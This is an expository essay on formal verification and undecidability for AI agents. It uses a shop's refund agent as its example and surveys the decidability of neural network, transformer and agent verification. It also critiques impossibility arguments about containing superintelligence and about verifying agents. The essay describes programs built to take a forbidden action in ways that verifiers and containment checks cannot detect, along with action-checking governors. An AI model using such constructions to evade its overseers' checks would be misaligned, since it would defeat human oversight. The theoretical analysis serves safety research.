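# Formal guarantees for general AI systems outside the decidable classes

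## What formal verification proves, and what makes a question undecidable

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program meets a written requirement. The method dates from the 1960s, when Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare worked out how to reason about programs step by step, using axioms and rules of inference as in geometry. Its best-known limit goes back to 1936, when Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can answer certain questions about what an arbitrary machine will eventually do. The standard example, which derives from his result, is the halting problem. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

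The halting problem limits what we can prove about AI agents, though less than it seems to. An agent here means a trained model that runs in a loop, with memory and tools, and chooses its own next actions. Because such a system can write and run any kind of code, people often conclude that proof can't provide guarantees about it. We need some precisely defined terms to work out how much of that argument holds.

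A *program* is a finite text in a language with fixed rules for what each instruction does. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. A *proof* is a chain of steps, each following from axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule. Hoare set out such axioms and rules for programs in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. A *verifier* is a program that takes another program and a specification and tries to establish that the program meets the specification. If the verifier succeeds, it certifies the program.

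### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop hands its refunds to an agent. A language model runs in a loop, reads customers' messages, writes small scripts to look up orders and work out sums, and pays customers by calling the function `refund(order, amount)`. The shop sets three rules:

1. Refunds total at most 1,000 euros a day.
2. No refund exceeds the order's price.
3. Every customer gets an answer.

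Read literally, rule 2 allows two full refunds on the same order. A correct proof that the system follows rule 2 would still allow this, because the proof covers the specification as written, even if the shop meant something else.

The loop makes the agent hard to reason about. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so one pass through it always finishes. Text generation repeats that pass until the model produces an end marker, which may never come, so implementers cap the number of repetitions. An agent runs the capped model inside another loop, and stopping may then no longer be guaranteed.

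### All inputs, or some

Testing the shop's agent on ten thousand old complaints would show only how it handles those complaints. Edsger Dijkstra said that tests can reveal bugs but never their absence, though, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes, he also knew that if a function has finitely many inputs, trying them all is a proof. That exception doesn't help in practice with the refund agent, because a message of 200 characters from an alphabet of 100 symbols can take 10^400 forms, which is far too many to test.

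Proof gets around this by reasoning about the program's steps instead of its inputs. Here is a loop that could do the paying for one day:

```
left = 1000
while True:
    order, amount = next_request()
    if 0 < amount <= min(left, price(order)):
        refund(order, amount)
        left = left - amount
```

The proof shows that whenever execution reaches the top of the loop, `left` is at least zero and the money paid so far plus `left` equals 1,000. This holds at the start, when the loop has paid nothing. Suppose it holds at the top of some pass. Either the condition fails and nothing changes, or the loop pays out an amount no larger than `left` and then lowers `left` by the same amount, so it also holds at the top of the next pass. The day's refunds therefore never exceed 1,000 euros for any sequence of requests, however long. The comparison with `price(order)` also establishes rule 2.

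A claim of this type is an *invariant*, which *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) defines as a formula that is true in all states of all possible executions. The proof above assumes only that `next_request()` returns an order and a number and cannot change `left` or call `refund` itself. The function can otherwise contain anything, including a language model.

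### Three guarantees

Floyd's 1967 method, as Lamport recounts, dealt with two properties of programs that are supposed to finish. *Partial correctness* means that if the program stops, its result meets the specification. *Termination* means that it does stop. Manna and Pnueli (1975), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, treat the combination, *total correctness*, which means that the program stops and its result meets the specification. A script that runs forever is partially correct for every specification, because it never delivers a wrong result, but it is never totally correct.

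Many systems are not supposed to finish. Lamport wrote algorithms for several processes running at once, few of which were meant to terminate, and in 1977 he generalised Floyd's pair into safety and liveness. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, a *liveness property* that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supplied the exact definition of liveness and set it beside one of safety. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every execution it can produce belongs to the set. Then:

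- A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can put things right.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning, however bad it looks, has some continuation that satisfies the property.

Rules 1 and 2 are safety properties. If the agent has paid out 1,001 euros by three in the afternoon, the record up to that moment proves the violation, and nothing later can undo it. Rule 3 is a liveness property, which Alpern and Schneider list as "guaranteed service". A customer who has waited nine days may still get a reply on the tenth. With a deadline ("an answer within 24 hours"), the rule becomes a safety property, since 24 hours without an answer proves a violation.

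Safety and liveness properties need different proof arguments. Safety proofs rest on invariants like the one above. Liveness proofs need some quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever, such as the number of customers still in a closed queue. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property in their sense is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any requirement about single executions can be split into a part suited to each technique. The standard example is total correctness, which combines partial correctness (a safety property) with termination (a liveness property).

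The shop may want three guarantees for the refund agent. The first is termination, for each script and each conversation but not for the agent as a whole, which should keep running. The second is correctness. A script that works out the refund for three items out of five should return the price of those three items. The third is bounded behaviour, which rules 1 and 2 express. None of the three implies the others. For example, an agent that does nothing obeys rules 1 and 2, and an agent that replies "no" to everyone obeys rule 3.

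### Sound and complete verifiers

A *sound* verifier never certifies a system that violates the specification, and a *complete* verifier certifies every system that meets it. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that refuses everything is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2011) similarly observe in *Proving Program Termination* that a tool that always answers "unknown" is never wrong, so the practical work is to make that answer rare.

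Someone who relies on a certificate needs soundness above all. An incomplete verifier fails to pass some good scripts, which is a nuisance for the shop, but an unsound one can pass a bad script that loses the shop the money in its till. When a sound but incomplete verifier fails to pass a script, that does not prove the script is bad.

A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if one algorithm answers every case correctly in finite time. A verifier that is sound, complete and always finishes would decide whether any given program has the property it checks. Whether a program will halt is the classic undecidable question.

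### The halting problem

Suppose somebody has written a program D that takes any program *p* and any input *x*, always finishes, and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever" for *p* on *x*. Then anybody can write this:

```
G(p):
    if D(p, p) outputs "stops": loop forever
    otherwise: stop
```

When G runs on its own text, it loops forever if D(G, G) outputs "stops", and it stops if D(G, G) outputs "runs forever". D is wrong in both cases, so D does not exist. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives this proof in three lines. The contradiction arises because D must be right about every program, including G, so it holds however clever D is and however long D takes to answer.

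We can still confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. A property is *confirmable* (also called "semi-decidable") if some algorithm eventually outputs yes whenever the property holds, though it may run forever when it doesn't. Halting is confirmable, but running forever is not. If it were, we could run the two confirming algorithms side by side on any program, and one would eventually output yes. Together they would decide whether the program halts, as the impossible D was supposed to.

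### Rice's theorem

Halting might look like a freak case. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that it is the normal one. His theorem concerns the sets of numbers that programs can list, and its usual modern form covers what programs compute in general. No algorithm decides, for every program, whether the program has a given property, provided that two conditions hold:

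- The property concerns behaviour. Two programs that behave the same on every input either both have it or both lack it.
- Some programs have the property and others lack it.

The proof reduces the halting problem to any such question. It assumes that a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property (if it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property), and it picks some program *q* that has the property. For any computation M, we can write a new program that runs M silently to its end and then behaves like *q*. If M stops, the new program behaves like *q* and has the property. If M never stops, the new program never does anything and lacks the property. An algorithm that could decide the property would therefore decide whether M stops.

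The first condition excludes questions about a script's text or running time. A text search can determine whether a script contains the word `refund`. The theorem also does not apply to whether a script stops within 10,000 steps, because two scripts with identical results can differ in running time. Running the script for 10,000 steps answers that question. The second condition excludes questions that have the same answer for every program, such as whether a program either stops or does not.

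Undecidability also applies to programs that take actions in the world, such as making payments, and not only to those that output numbers. Pérez-Acle proves that if a rule judges programs only by what an observer sees them do, and permits some and forbids others, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule permits it.

### Decidable, confirmable, neither

"Undecidable" covers questions of unequal difficulty, and three scripts, adapted from Pérez-Acle's examples, show the differences.

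The first script checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and refunds 2,000 euros as soon as it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops after a million steps. Whether a script breaks the 1,000-euro limit within a million steps is decidable for every script, because we can run it for that many steps and check.

Without the cut-off, the script breaks the limit only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have found no such number below 4 × 10^18, but they have not proved that none exists. If a script breaks the limit, an observer can confirm it by seeing the forbidden payment go out. No algorithm can confirm compliance in every case where a script complies, because if the script runs an arbitrary computation M instead of searching for a number, it complies exactly when M runs forever, and no algorithm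 can confirm that for every M that does.

For rule 3, the third script numbers the customers and runs M for *n* steps when customer *n* writes in. If M is still running after those steps, the script replies; if M has stopped, the script hangs. It answers every customer exactly when M never stops, so compliance with rule 3 is not confirmable. Violations are not confirmable either, because a script that runs M to the end before answering anyone leaves customers waiting forever exactly when M never stops. Whether a script answers every customer is therefore undecidable. Pérez-Acle shows that the same three results hold for a confidentiality rule requiring that a program's published output not depend on a secret.

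### Every program, or this one

These labels apply to questions about all programs at once. For a yes-or-no question about a single program, some algorithm always gives the right answer. Suppose one program prints "safe" and another prints "unsafe". One of them is correct about the Goldbach script without its cut-off, so an algorithm with the right answer exists. Nobody knows which one is correct because Goldbach's conjecture is unsolved, not because the question is undecidable.

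Arguments about AI guarantees often confuse whether one algorithm can judge every program with whether somebody can prove a particular program safe. The theorems rule out only the general algorithm. Rice himself added, right after his result, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The payment loop above is written in Python, a Turing-complete language, or one that can express any computation a computer can perform. The halting problem is undecidable for Python programs in general, but the proof about this loop took one paragraph.

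A program can be provably safe even if a particular verifier can't certify it. Pérez-Acle describes such a program for any sound verifier that works with *certificates*, finite pieces of evidence that a simple, always-terminating program can check. Pérez-Acle's program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the verifier would accept, and makes the forbidden payment if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would pay, and the sound verifier would have certified an unsafe program, which is impossible. So the search never succeeds, the program never pays, and the verifier can't certify it even though it is safe. This argument proves that the program is safe, given that the verifier is sound. A second verifier with the first verifier's soundness among its axioms could certify the program, but it would fail to certify some other safe program.

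The refund agent involves both kinds of work. The payment loop is a fixed program, and the shop can prove before opening that it obeys rules 1 and 2. The scripts, however, have not been written yet. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can correctly accept or reject every script the model could produce if there are no limits on the scripts' language or running time and "unknown" is not an allowed answer. The proof about the loop also doesn't establish rule 3, because if `next_request()` never returns, no money leaves the shop but the customer waits forever.

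## Finding out whether a given AI system falls outside the decidable classes

Decidability is a property of a question about a class of systems, and every system belongs to many classes. The shop's payment loop, for example, is a Python program, but it also belongs to the much smaller class of programs whose spending limit follows from one simple invariant. To place an AI system, we look for the narrowest class that contains it and for which someone has proved whether our question is decidable. If the question is undecidable for that class, any sound verifier that always finishes must sometimes return "unknown".

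A system's class depends mostly on whether its input length, the number of digits it stores, its memory or its running time can grow without limit. It is easiest to start with the network alone, where the designers have capped almost everything, and then add the other parts.

### Networks that run once

A feedforward network passes numbers through a fixed series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a simple function to it, most often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines the verification question for a network N as whether some input x and its output N(x) together satisfy a property P. If P describes a violation, the answer "no" guarantees that no input produces that violation.

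The question is decidable for ReLU networks when P is made of linear inequalities. Each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero. If we fix which of these each neuron does, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check whether the inequalities have a solution. A network with k neurons has at most 2^k such patterns, so we can try them all.

This question can take very long to answer. Isac and colleagues report that it is NP-complete, a result that goes back to *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017). In an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but every known general method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. An earlier argument that solutions are quick to check was incomplete,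 because an input made of real numbers may have infinitely many digits. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies the missing bound on the size of the solution.

Verification is PSPACE-hard when a network's numbers are rounded to a few bits and the specification refers to those bits. This means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which most researchers believe makes it harder than any problem in NP.

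Other networks use the sigmoid function, e^x/(e^x + 1), or its relative tanh, and whether their verification is decidable depends on an open question. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Isac and colleagues proved that verification is decidable for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic activation, ln(max(x, 0) + 1), if and only if such an algorithm exists.

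In one direction the proof is a translation, because the exponential function can express all of these activations. The other direction has to build multiplication out of activations, and it goes through logarithms, which turn products into sums. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1) = ln x,

where σ is the sigmoid. The third term comes from the logarithmic activation, which few networks use, and without it only the first direction stands. Verification of ordinary sigmoid and tanh networks is therefore decidable if Tarski's problem has a positive answer, and might be decidable even if it doesn't.

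*Verisig* (2018) proves decidability for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the parameters, and argues that the general question becomes decidable if every constraint is relaxed by a small amount. Tarski's problem concerns exact real numbers, but a sigmoid network on actual hardware rounds to a fixed number of bits, which leaves finitely many inputs to check.

A recurrent network feeds its internal state back into itself at every step, so it has no fixed running time. Isac and colleagues note that recurrent sigmoid networks can be Turing-complete. Whether such a network ever reaches a given state is then undecidable. This result depends on numerical precision. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brosamle and Eckstein, 2026) describes a construction in which the digits of the internal state hold the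 entire contents of a Turing machine, an abstract computer with an unlimited tape. The number of digits therefore has to grow with the memory the machine uses. With a fixed number of digits, the network has finitely many states, so once its input has ended we can find out whether it reaches a given state by running it until it stops or a state repeats.

### Transformers that read a text

Language models are transformers, networks that read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and use *attention* to weigh the tokens against each other. The simplest kind to analyse is an encoder, which reads a text and returns a single yes-or-no verdict, as a spam filter does. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange asked in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) whether an algorithm can determine, for every encoder, whether it answers yes to at least one text. Questions about safety reduce to this one, because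 a filter is safe if it never answers yes to a bad text.

With exact arithmetic and texts of any length, it is undecidable whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. The proof uses tiling puzzles, which consist of a set of tiles and rules about which tiles may be neighbours. A solution fills a triangle of some size, starting with a given first tile and ending with a given last one. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists. For each puzzle, Sälzer and colleagues built an encoder that treats a text as a list of tiles, works out each tile's row and column from its position, and accepts only if all neighbours match. The encoder accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution. It never loops, so the undecidability comes entirely from the unlimited length of the texts. The problem remains undecidable if the precision grows only with the logarithm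 of the length.

With fixed precision, we can decide whether an encoder accepts any text. An encoder with b bits can distinguish at most 2^b numbers, so a very long text must contain stretches we can cut without changing the encoder's answer. If the encoder accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in a polynomial of the encoder's size, so we need to search only up to that length. But for encoders with fixed precision and arbitrary position encodings (the numbers that mark where each token stands), the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, which provably rules out any polynomial-time method.

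The undecidability proof also assumes hardmax attention, which gives weight only to the highest-scoring tokens. Commercial models use softmax, which gives some weight to every token, and Sälzer and colleagues left that case open.

### Transformers that write at length

A language model also reads what it has written so far. If it can write unlimited intermediate text before it answers (a *chain of thought*), it can use that text as working memory. Several researchers have proved that such transformers are Turing-complete, but each proof assumes that some resource can grow. Cui, Wei and He (2026) compiled these assumptions in *Position*. In the early proof by Jorge Pérez and colleagues, every new token can attend to the whole input and everything written since, and the numbers have unlimited precision. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's 2024 proof keeps the growing context and needs only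 logarithmic precision, but it also requires changes to the standard architecture. Brosamle and Eckstein's proof needs even less precision, but the depth and width of their model grow with the number of steps. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to softmax attention, provided that the position encoding is relative (it measures distances between tokens).

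In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) fix the precision and the number of parameters and let only the context window (the stretch of recent tokens that the model can see) grow. They treat the window as a queue: the model reads the oldest token, writes a new one at the end, and the window moves on by one place. This is enough to simulate any Turing machine. A computation of t steps that uses s memory cells takes a window of about s tokens and a chain of thought of about t × s tokens. The converse also holds, so the length of the window matches the amount of memory. The proof assumes hardmax attention and places no limit on how much the model may write.

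Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They prove that a single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing-complete, however long its chain of thought. Rounding makes the position encodings repeat and pushes small attention weights to zero, so the model eventually fails at tasks as simple as arithmetic on expressions of any length. Both results are correct. Li and Wang use a formula to adjust the position encoding whenever the window grows, so longer inputs go to a slightly different transformer. Cui and colleagues define Turing-completeness as requiring, for every computable function, one system that handles inputs of all lengths. On that definition, most of the proofs concern a series of ever larger models, which nobody deploys.

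### One deployed model

A deployed model has fixed weights, a fixed precision and a maximum window size. If it always picks the most likely next token and sees only the last N tokens, its next token depends only on those N tokens, and there are finitely many possible windows of that length. The model must therefore either stop or return to an earlier window and repeat itself forever, so whether it stops is decidable. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, likewise concludes that for deployed language models the obstacle is NP-hardness and that undecidability does not apply.

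In practice this finiteness helps very little. With 100,000 possible tokens, the number of prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens is

100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000.

A machine that tested a billion billion prompts per second would test about 3 × 10^35 in ten billion years. A window of a million tokens would raise the exponent from 5,000 to five million. A cleverer search may do much better on a particular model, but it isn't guaranteed to. For the encoders in Sälzer and colleagues' undecidability proof, the question is still NP-complete when the text is limited to a given number of tokens.

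### Loops, memory and code

Conversations can outgrow the model's context window, and a program outside the model must then choose which tokens the model receives. Cui and colleagues prove that this program can affect the system's computational power more than the model does. If the program replaces old text with a summary that fits in the window, the system has no more power than a machine with a constant amount of memory. Such a system can't check, for inputs of every length, whether the second half of a text repeats the first. If the program instead keeps the full text in a queue, feeds the model from the front and adds each new token at the back, the system has memory proportional to the length of the input. With read and write access to unlimited external memory, the system is Turing-complete.

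If the outside program can run Python, the system is not in any of the decidable classes. The Python interpreter can do all the computing, so the system is Turing-complete whatever the model is, as Cui and colleagues point out.

An agent reaches the same power with much simpler tools. Qiao and colleagues model an agent as two fixed-precision transformers, one that decides whether to continue and one that carries out the next operation, plus a memory and four simple tools that connect them. The agent runs in a loop, and on each pass it carries out one step of a chosen Turing machine and writes the result to memory. A computation of t steps takes at most t + 1 passes. The tools are the same for every Turing machine, and only the transformers differ. *Neural Paging* (Chen and Liu, 2026) gives a similar proof for an agent whose external memory grows with the input, and presents it as a restatement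 of earlier results.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. An agent in a Turing-complete class isn't necessarily competent or dangerous. Qiao and colleagues also gave three open models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. At 30 operators, the models scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher when they worked in a loop, one operation at a time, than when they answered in one go. One of the models, GLM4.5-air, still got about one expression in six wrong in the loop.

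Undecidability arises even with a single agent if that agent runs any script that a customer pastes into a message. Predicting whether such a script will halt is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every script.

A loop can make verification undecidable even without a language model. Verification of a stand-alone ReLU network is decidable, but Isac and colleagues cite a proof that it becomes undecidable when the network repeatedly acts on an environment and the specification, written in a logic called CTL, concerns the possible futures branching from each state.

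### The objection that real computers are finite

Engineers sometimes object that undecidability is irrelevant because every real computer has finite memory. A machine with M bits has at most 2^M states, so a program that runs on it without outside input must halt or repeat a state within 2^M steps. Strictly speaking, whether it halts is therefore decidable.

Melo and colleagues reply that to check one computer we would need a much bigger one, which we would then have to check as well. This overstates how much memory the check takes. If a program uses M bits of memory, we can run it beside an M-bit counter, which roughly doubles the memory needed. The problem is time. Even for a megabit of memory, which is tiny by current standards, the counter would have to run to 2^1,000,000, or about 10^301,030. No known general method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Melo and colleagues also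 make this point, and suggest 2^80 as an example of a manageable number.

The objection also wrongly assumes that the memory is fixed. An agent that keeps its notes in a rented database gets more space whenever it needs some, and new messages keep arriving. An exhaustive check of a machine wouldn't cover the same machine with a larger disk, whereas a proof that holds for any amount of memory would.

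The objection is useful where the limits are small and something enforces them, as with a script that may take only 10,000 steps.

### The classes in a table

"Exact" in the table means arithmetic without rounding.

| Architecture and assumptions | Question | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward ReLU network, exact | Can some input violate a linear specification? | Decidable, NP-complete | Isac and colleagues |
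| ReLU network with numbers of a few bits | The same, for a specification about bits | Decidable, PSPACE-hard | Isac and colleagues |
| Sigmoid or tanh network, exact | Can some input violate a linear specification? | Open; decidable if Tarski's problem has a positive answer | Isac and colleagues |
| Recurrent sigmoid network, unlimited precision | Does it ever reach a given state? | Undecidable | Isac and colleagues |
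| Transformer encoder, hardmax, exact or logarithmic precision, any text length | Does any text get a yes? | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Transformer encoder, fixed precision, any text length | Does any text get a yes? | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard with arbitrary position encodings | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Transformer with unlimited chain of thought, fixed precision, hardmax, window as long as needed | Does it stop on a given prompt? | Undecidable | Li and Wang |
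| One model with fixed window and precision, old text summarised | Does it stop on a given prompt? | Decidable | Cui and colleagues |
| The same model with unlimited external memory or Python | Does it stop on a given prompt? | Undecidable | Cui and colleagues, Qiao and colleagues |

### Questions to ask of a system

Someone who has to judge a claimed guarantee can place the system by asking:

1. Does the claim cover only the model, or also the loop, the memory and the tools?
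2. What exactly does it claim, and for which inputs?
3. Which of input length, precision, memory and running time have a limit, and what enforces it?
4. Can the system run code, and who can write that code?
5. Are the limits small enough for anyone to finish the check?

The answer differs between parts of the refund agent. The language model has a fixed context window and fixed precision, so any question about a single pass is decidable, though there are far too many possible prompts to try them all. A cap on the length of each reply makes questions about a whole reply decidable too.

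A shop's AI agent stays within the decidable classes during a conversation if it retains only a summary that fits in its context window. If it can write notes about customers to a database without a size limit and read them back, it has the external memory that makes an agent Turing-complete.

Because the scripts may run for any length of time, the agent falls outside the decidable classes whatever the shop does about its notes. A limit on steps, enforced by the program that runs the scripts, would help a verifier. A smaller or more predictable model wouldn't help, because the verifier would still have to cope with every possible script.

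The relevant class also depends on the rule. As long as no script can call `refund` or change the loop's variables, rules 1 and 2 concern only the payment loop, which the invariant already covers. A guarantee for rule 3 has to cover the scripts as well, since any of them might hang.

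## Reading the impossibility theorems

Several papers argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general AI system. Most of their proofs are variations on the halting problem or Rice's theorem, and the papers sometimes conclude more than they prove. What such a theorem means for the refund agent depends on which systems and which property it covers, what it requires of the verifier, and whether it describes the worst case or the typical one.

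### Harm as a halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no algorithm can reliably contain a machine far more intelligent than any human. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs a Turing machine T on an input I in isolation and then executes a procedure that harms humans. HaltHarm causes harm if and only if T halts on I. An algorithm that could predict, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm humans could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

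This theorem concerns procedures that must answer yes or no correctly for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment just as strictly. The controller must stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it run in every other case. A controller that sometimes stops a harmless program does not meet this definition, even though it would be useful in practice.

The step from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence relies on the assumptions that the machine can simulate any Turing machine and that its language contains a harmful operation. These assumptions are too weak to support the conclusion. In the shop's payment loop, `next_request()` may simulate any Turing machine, and Python lets a programmer write `refund(order, 5000)`, yet the loop never pays out more than 1,000 euros a day. HaltHarm is unpredictable because its author made it run an arbitrary computation and then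 the harmful operation, with nothing in between to prevent the harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues expect no help from formal verification, because it works only for highly restricted classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. The payment loop also uses a Turing-complete language and takes the state of the world as its input, but it still has a proof because the loop restricts how a request can reach `refund`.

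Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that in practice we must accept some positive error rate, however small, when we decide whether a machine is harmful. This holds for a verifier that must always answer yes or no, but one that may return "unknown" can avoid issuing false certificates entirely. They are more careful in their closing remarks. People run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident enough for practical purposes, but Alfonseca and colleagues write that we can't use computability theory to determine whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

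### Rules for an agent's actions

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) considers an agent instead of a bare program. The agent acts, the environment responds with a new perception, and the next action depends on the whole history so far. A rulebook is a set of good histories. An agent conforms if, after every good history, its next action keeps the history good whatever perception follows. Jilk uses Rice's theorem to conclude that no algorithm can check every agent against a rulebook that forbids something and always leaves a good action open.

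The model fits the shop well, since a daily limit depends on what the agent has already paid. But Jilk's proviso is too weak, because it lets the good action depend on the perception that comes after it. For example, a rule could require every reply to predict the customer's next message word for word. Whatever the customer writes, some reply would have been right, so the rule meets the proviso, yet no agent can obey it. Checking agents against this rule is trivial, because the answer is always no. The theorem holds if at least one computable agent obeys the rulebook and another breaks it. Rules 1 and 2 meet this condition, because an agent that never pays anything obeys both.

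Jilk says that people may still prove things about particular agents, such as one that never acts, but he has doubts about the amount of work involved. Developers would need a new proof after every change to the code, and for an agent that learns, the proof would have to account for everything the agent might ever perceive. Chip makers do verify their designs, but they have built microprocessors before and can fix the functional specification early, whereas developers of general intelligence keep revising theirs. Jilk therefore thinks it would be easier to verify a small governor that checks each action before it takes effect, which is similar to the monitors discussed later.

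### Why violations show and compliance does not

The scripts in the first section showed that violations of "never do X" can be confirmed but compliance cannot, and that neither can be confirmed for "every request gets an answer". Pérez-Acle proves that neither can be confirmed for confidentiality, and the proof requires two more programs.

Suppose the shop keeps one secret bit about each customer, recording whether it suspects fraud, and requires that a script's published output not depend on that bit.

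The first program runs an arbitrary computation M and then publishes the secret bit. If M never stops, the program outputs nothing whatever the bit's value, so it complies. If M stops, the program leaks the bit. An algorithm that confirmed every case of compliance would therefore confirm that M runs forever for every M that does, and no algorithm can do that.

The second program publishes 0 at once if the bit is 0. If the bit is 1, it runs M first and then publishes 0. If M stops, both outputs are a single 0, so the program complies. If M never stops, one output contains a 0 and the other stays empty, so the program leaks. This time, nobody can confirm the leak in every case.

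The second argument depends on what the observer can see. Pérez-Acle's observer reads the published output but has no clock, so it cannot tell a program that has gone silent from one that is slow. If the rule also forbade differences in timing, the first moment the two outputs differed would confirm a leak.

Pérez-Acle also proves which rules about visible behaviour are confirmable. An algorithm can confirm the members of a category if and only if a finite record of visible events is always enough to establish membership and an algorithm can list those records. This is why violations of the 1,000-euro limit are confirmable and compliance isn't.

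A quick way to apply this is to check whether a rule permits a program that runs forever and never does anything visible. If the rule permits this silent program but forbids some others, compliance isn't confirmable, because a program that has done nothing so far may be about to act. If it forbids the silent program but permits some others, violations aren't confirmable, for the same reason. Rules 1 and 2 permit the silent program, and rule 3 forbids it.

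Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to require something that a program visibly does. The rule "On this test order, the script writes a log entry before it does anything else" is confirmable, because one run shows whether the script complies. But it gives the shop a much weaker guarantee, since a script can write its log entry and then overpay.

Watching a program for longer doesn't confirm that it will never take a forbidden action. Pérez-Acle ran the program that takes a forbidden action if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, using tests ranging from ten to a million steps. It passed every test, and by the end it had checked all even numbers up to 2,000,004. He ran the same tests on a program that checks the false conjecture that every square is below one million, and it took the forbidden action at step 1,001. A sound certificate that the Goldbach program never takes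 the forbidden action would prove Goldbach's conjecture.

### The safe program that a verifier misses

The first section described a safe program that a sound verifier cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and makes the forbidden payment if it finds one. Pérez-Acle also calculates the program's length. The program contains the verifier's text and a fixed piece of code that does the searching and paying, so a verifier of n bits misses a safe program of about n bits. Anyone who has the verifier can write that program.

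He built such programs for four simple verifiers, one of which certifies a program if its text contains no forbidden operation. The verifiers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the extra code added 938 to 949 characters. None of the verifiers certified the program written against it, and none of the four programs took the forbidden action within 100,000 steps.

Every sound verifier misses infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, we could add a list of them to the verifier, and the enlarged verifier would confirm exactly the safe programs, which is impossible.

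This has limited practical importance for the shop, because the program in the proof does no useful work and the shop loses nothing by refusing it. Before buying a verifier, the shop would want to know how many useful scripts the verifier would miss, and the theorem gives no estimate of that.

### Random letters and simple rules

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that verifiers fail on cases that contain too much information. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million repetitions of the letter "a" have low complexity, while most texts of random letters have high complexity because no program much shorter than the text can reproduce it.

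Hasan encodes a single interaction (the input, the system's output and the policy) as a string x and writes P(x) for the claim that the output obeys the policy. The theorem states that, for any sound formal system and all sufficiently large n, the system cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose a sound formal system could prove, for some large n, that no program of n bits or fewer outputs a particular string x. Then we could write a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of a statement of this form, and outputs the x in it. The program consists of a fixed text and the digits of n, so its length is a constant plus roughly log n. For large n that is far less than n, so the program's output makes the proved statement false. A sound system proves no false statements, so it cannot have such a proof.

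The argument doesn't depend on P. The formal system cannot prove the second half of the statement, that x is complex, because of a limit Gregory Chaitin established in 1974. It may be able to prove the first half, that x satisfies P. Hasan nevertheless derives a corollary about P alone, that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity.

The refund agent is a counterexample to the corollary. A customer sends 10,000 random letters, and the agent refunds 20 euros on a 50-euro order. The case complies with rule 2 because 20 is less than 50, and a verifier can establish this with one comparison, however random the letters are. The corollary fails for every policy that an algorithm can check case by case, which would normally include the vehicle stopping distances that Hasan mentions. If no algorithm can confirm all compliant cases, every verifier fails to confirm some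 of them, but the reason is computability, not K(x).

Hasan recommends that systems attach to each output a proof that it obeys the policy. The advice is sensible but conflicts with the corollary. In Hasan's model, certifying a case means having such a proof, so if the corollary were true, the recommended proofs would not exist for the cases that need them.

### Safe, trusted and general

In Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI system is itself the verifier. They give three familiar words strict meanings:

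- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) if it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

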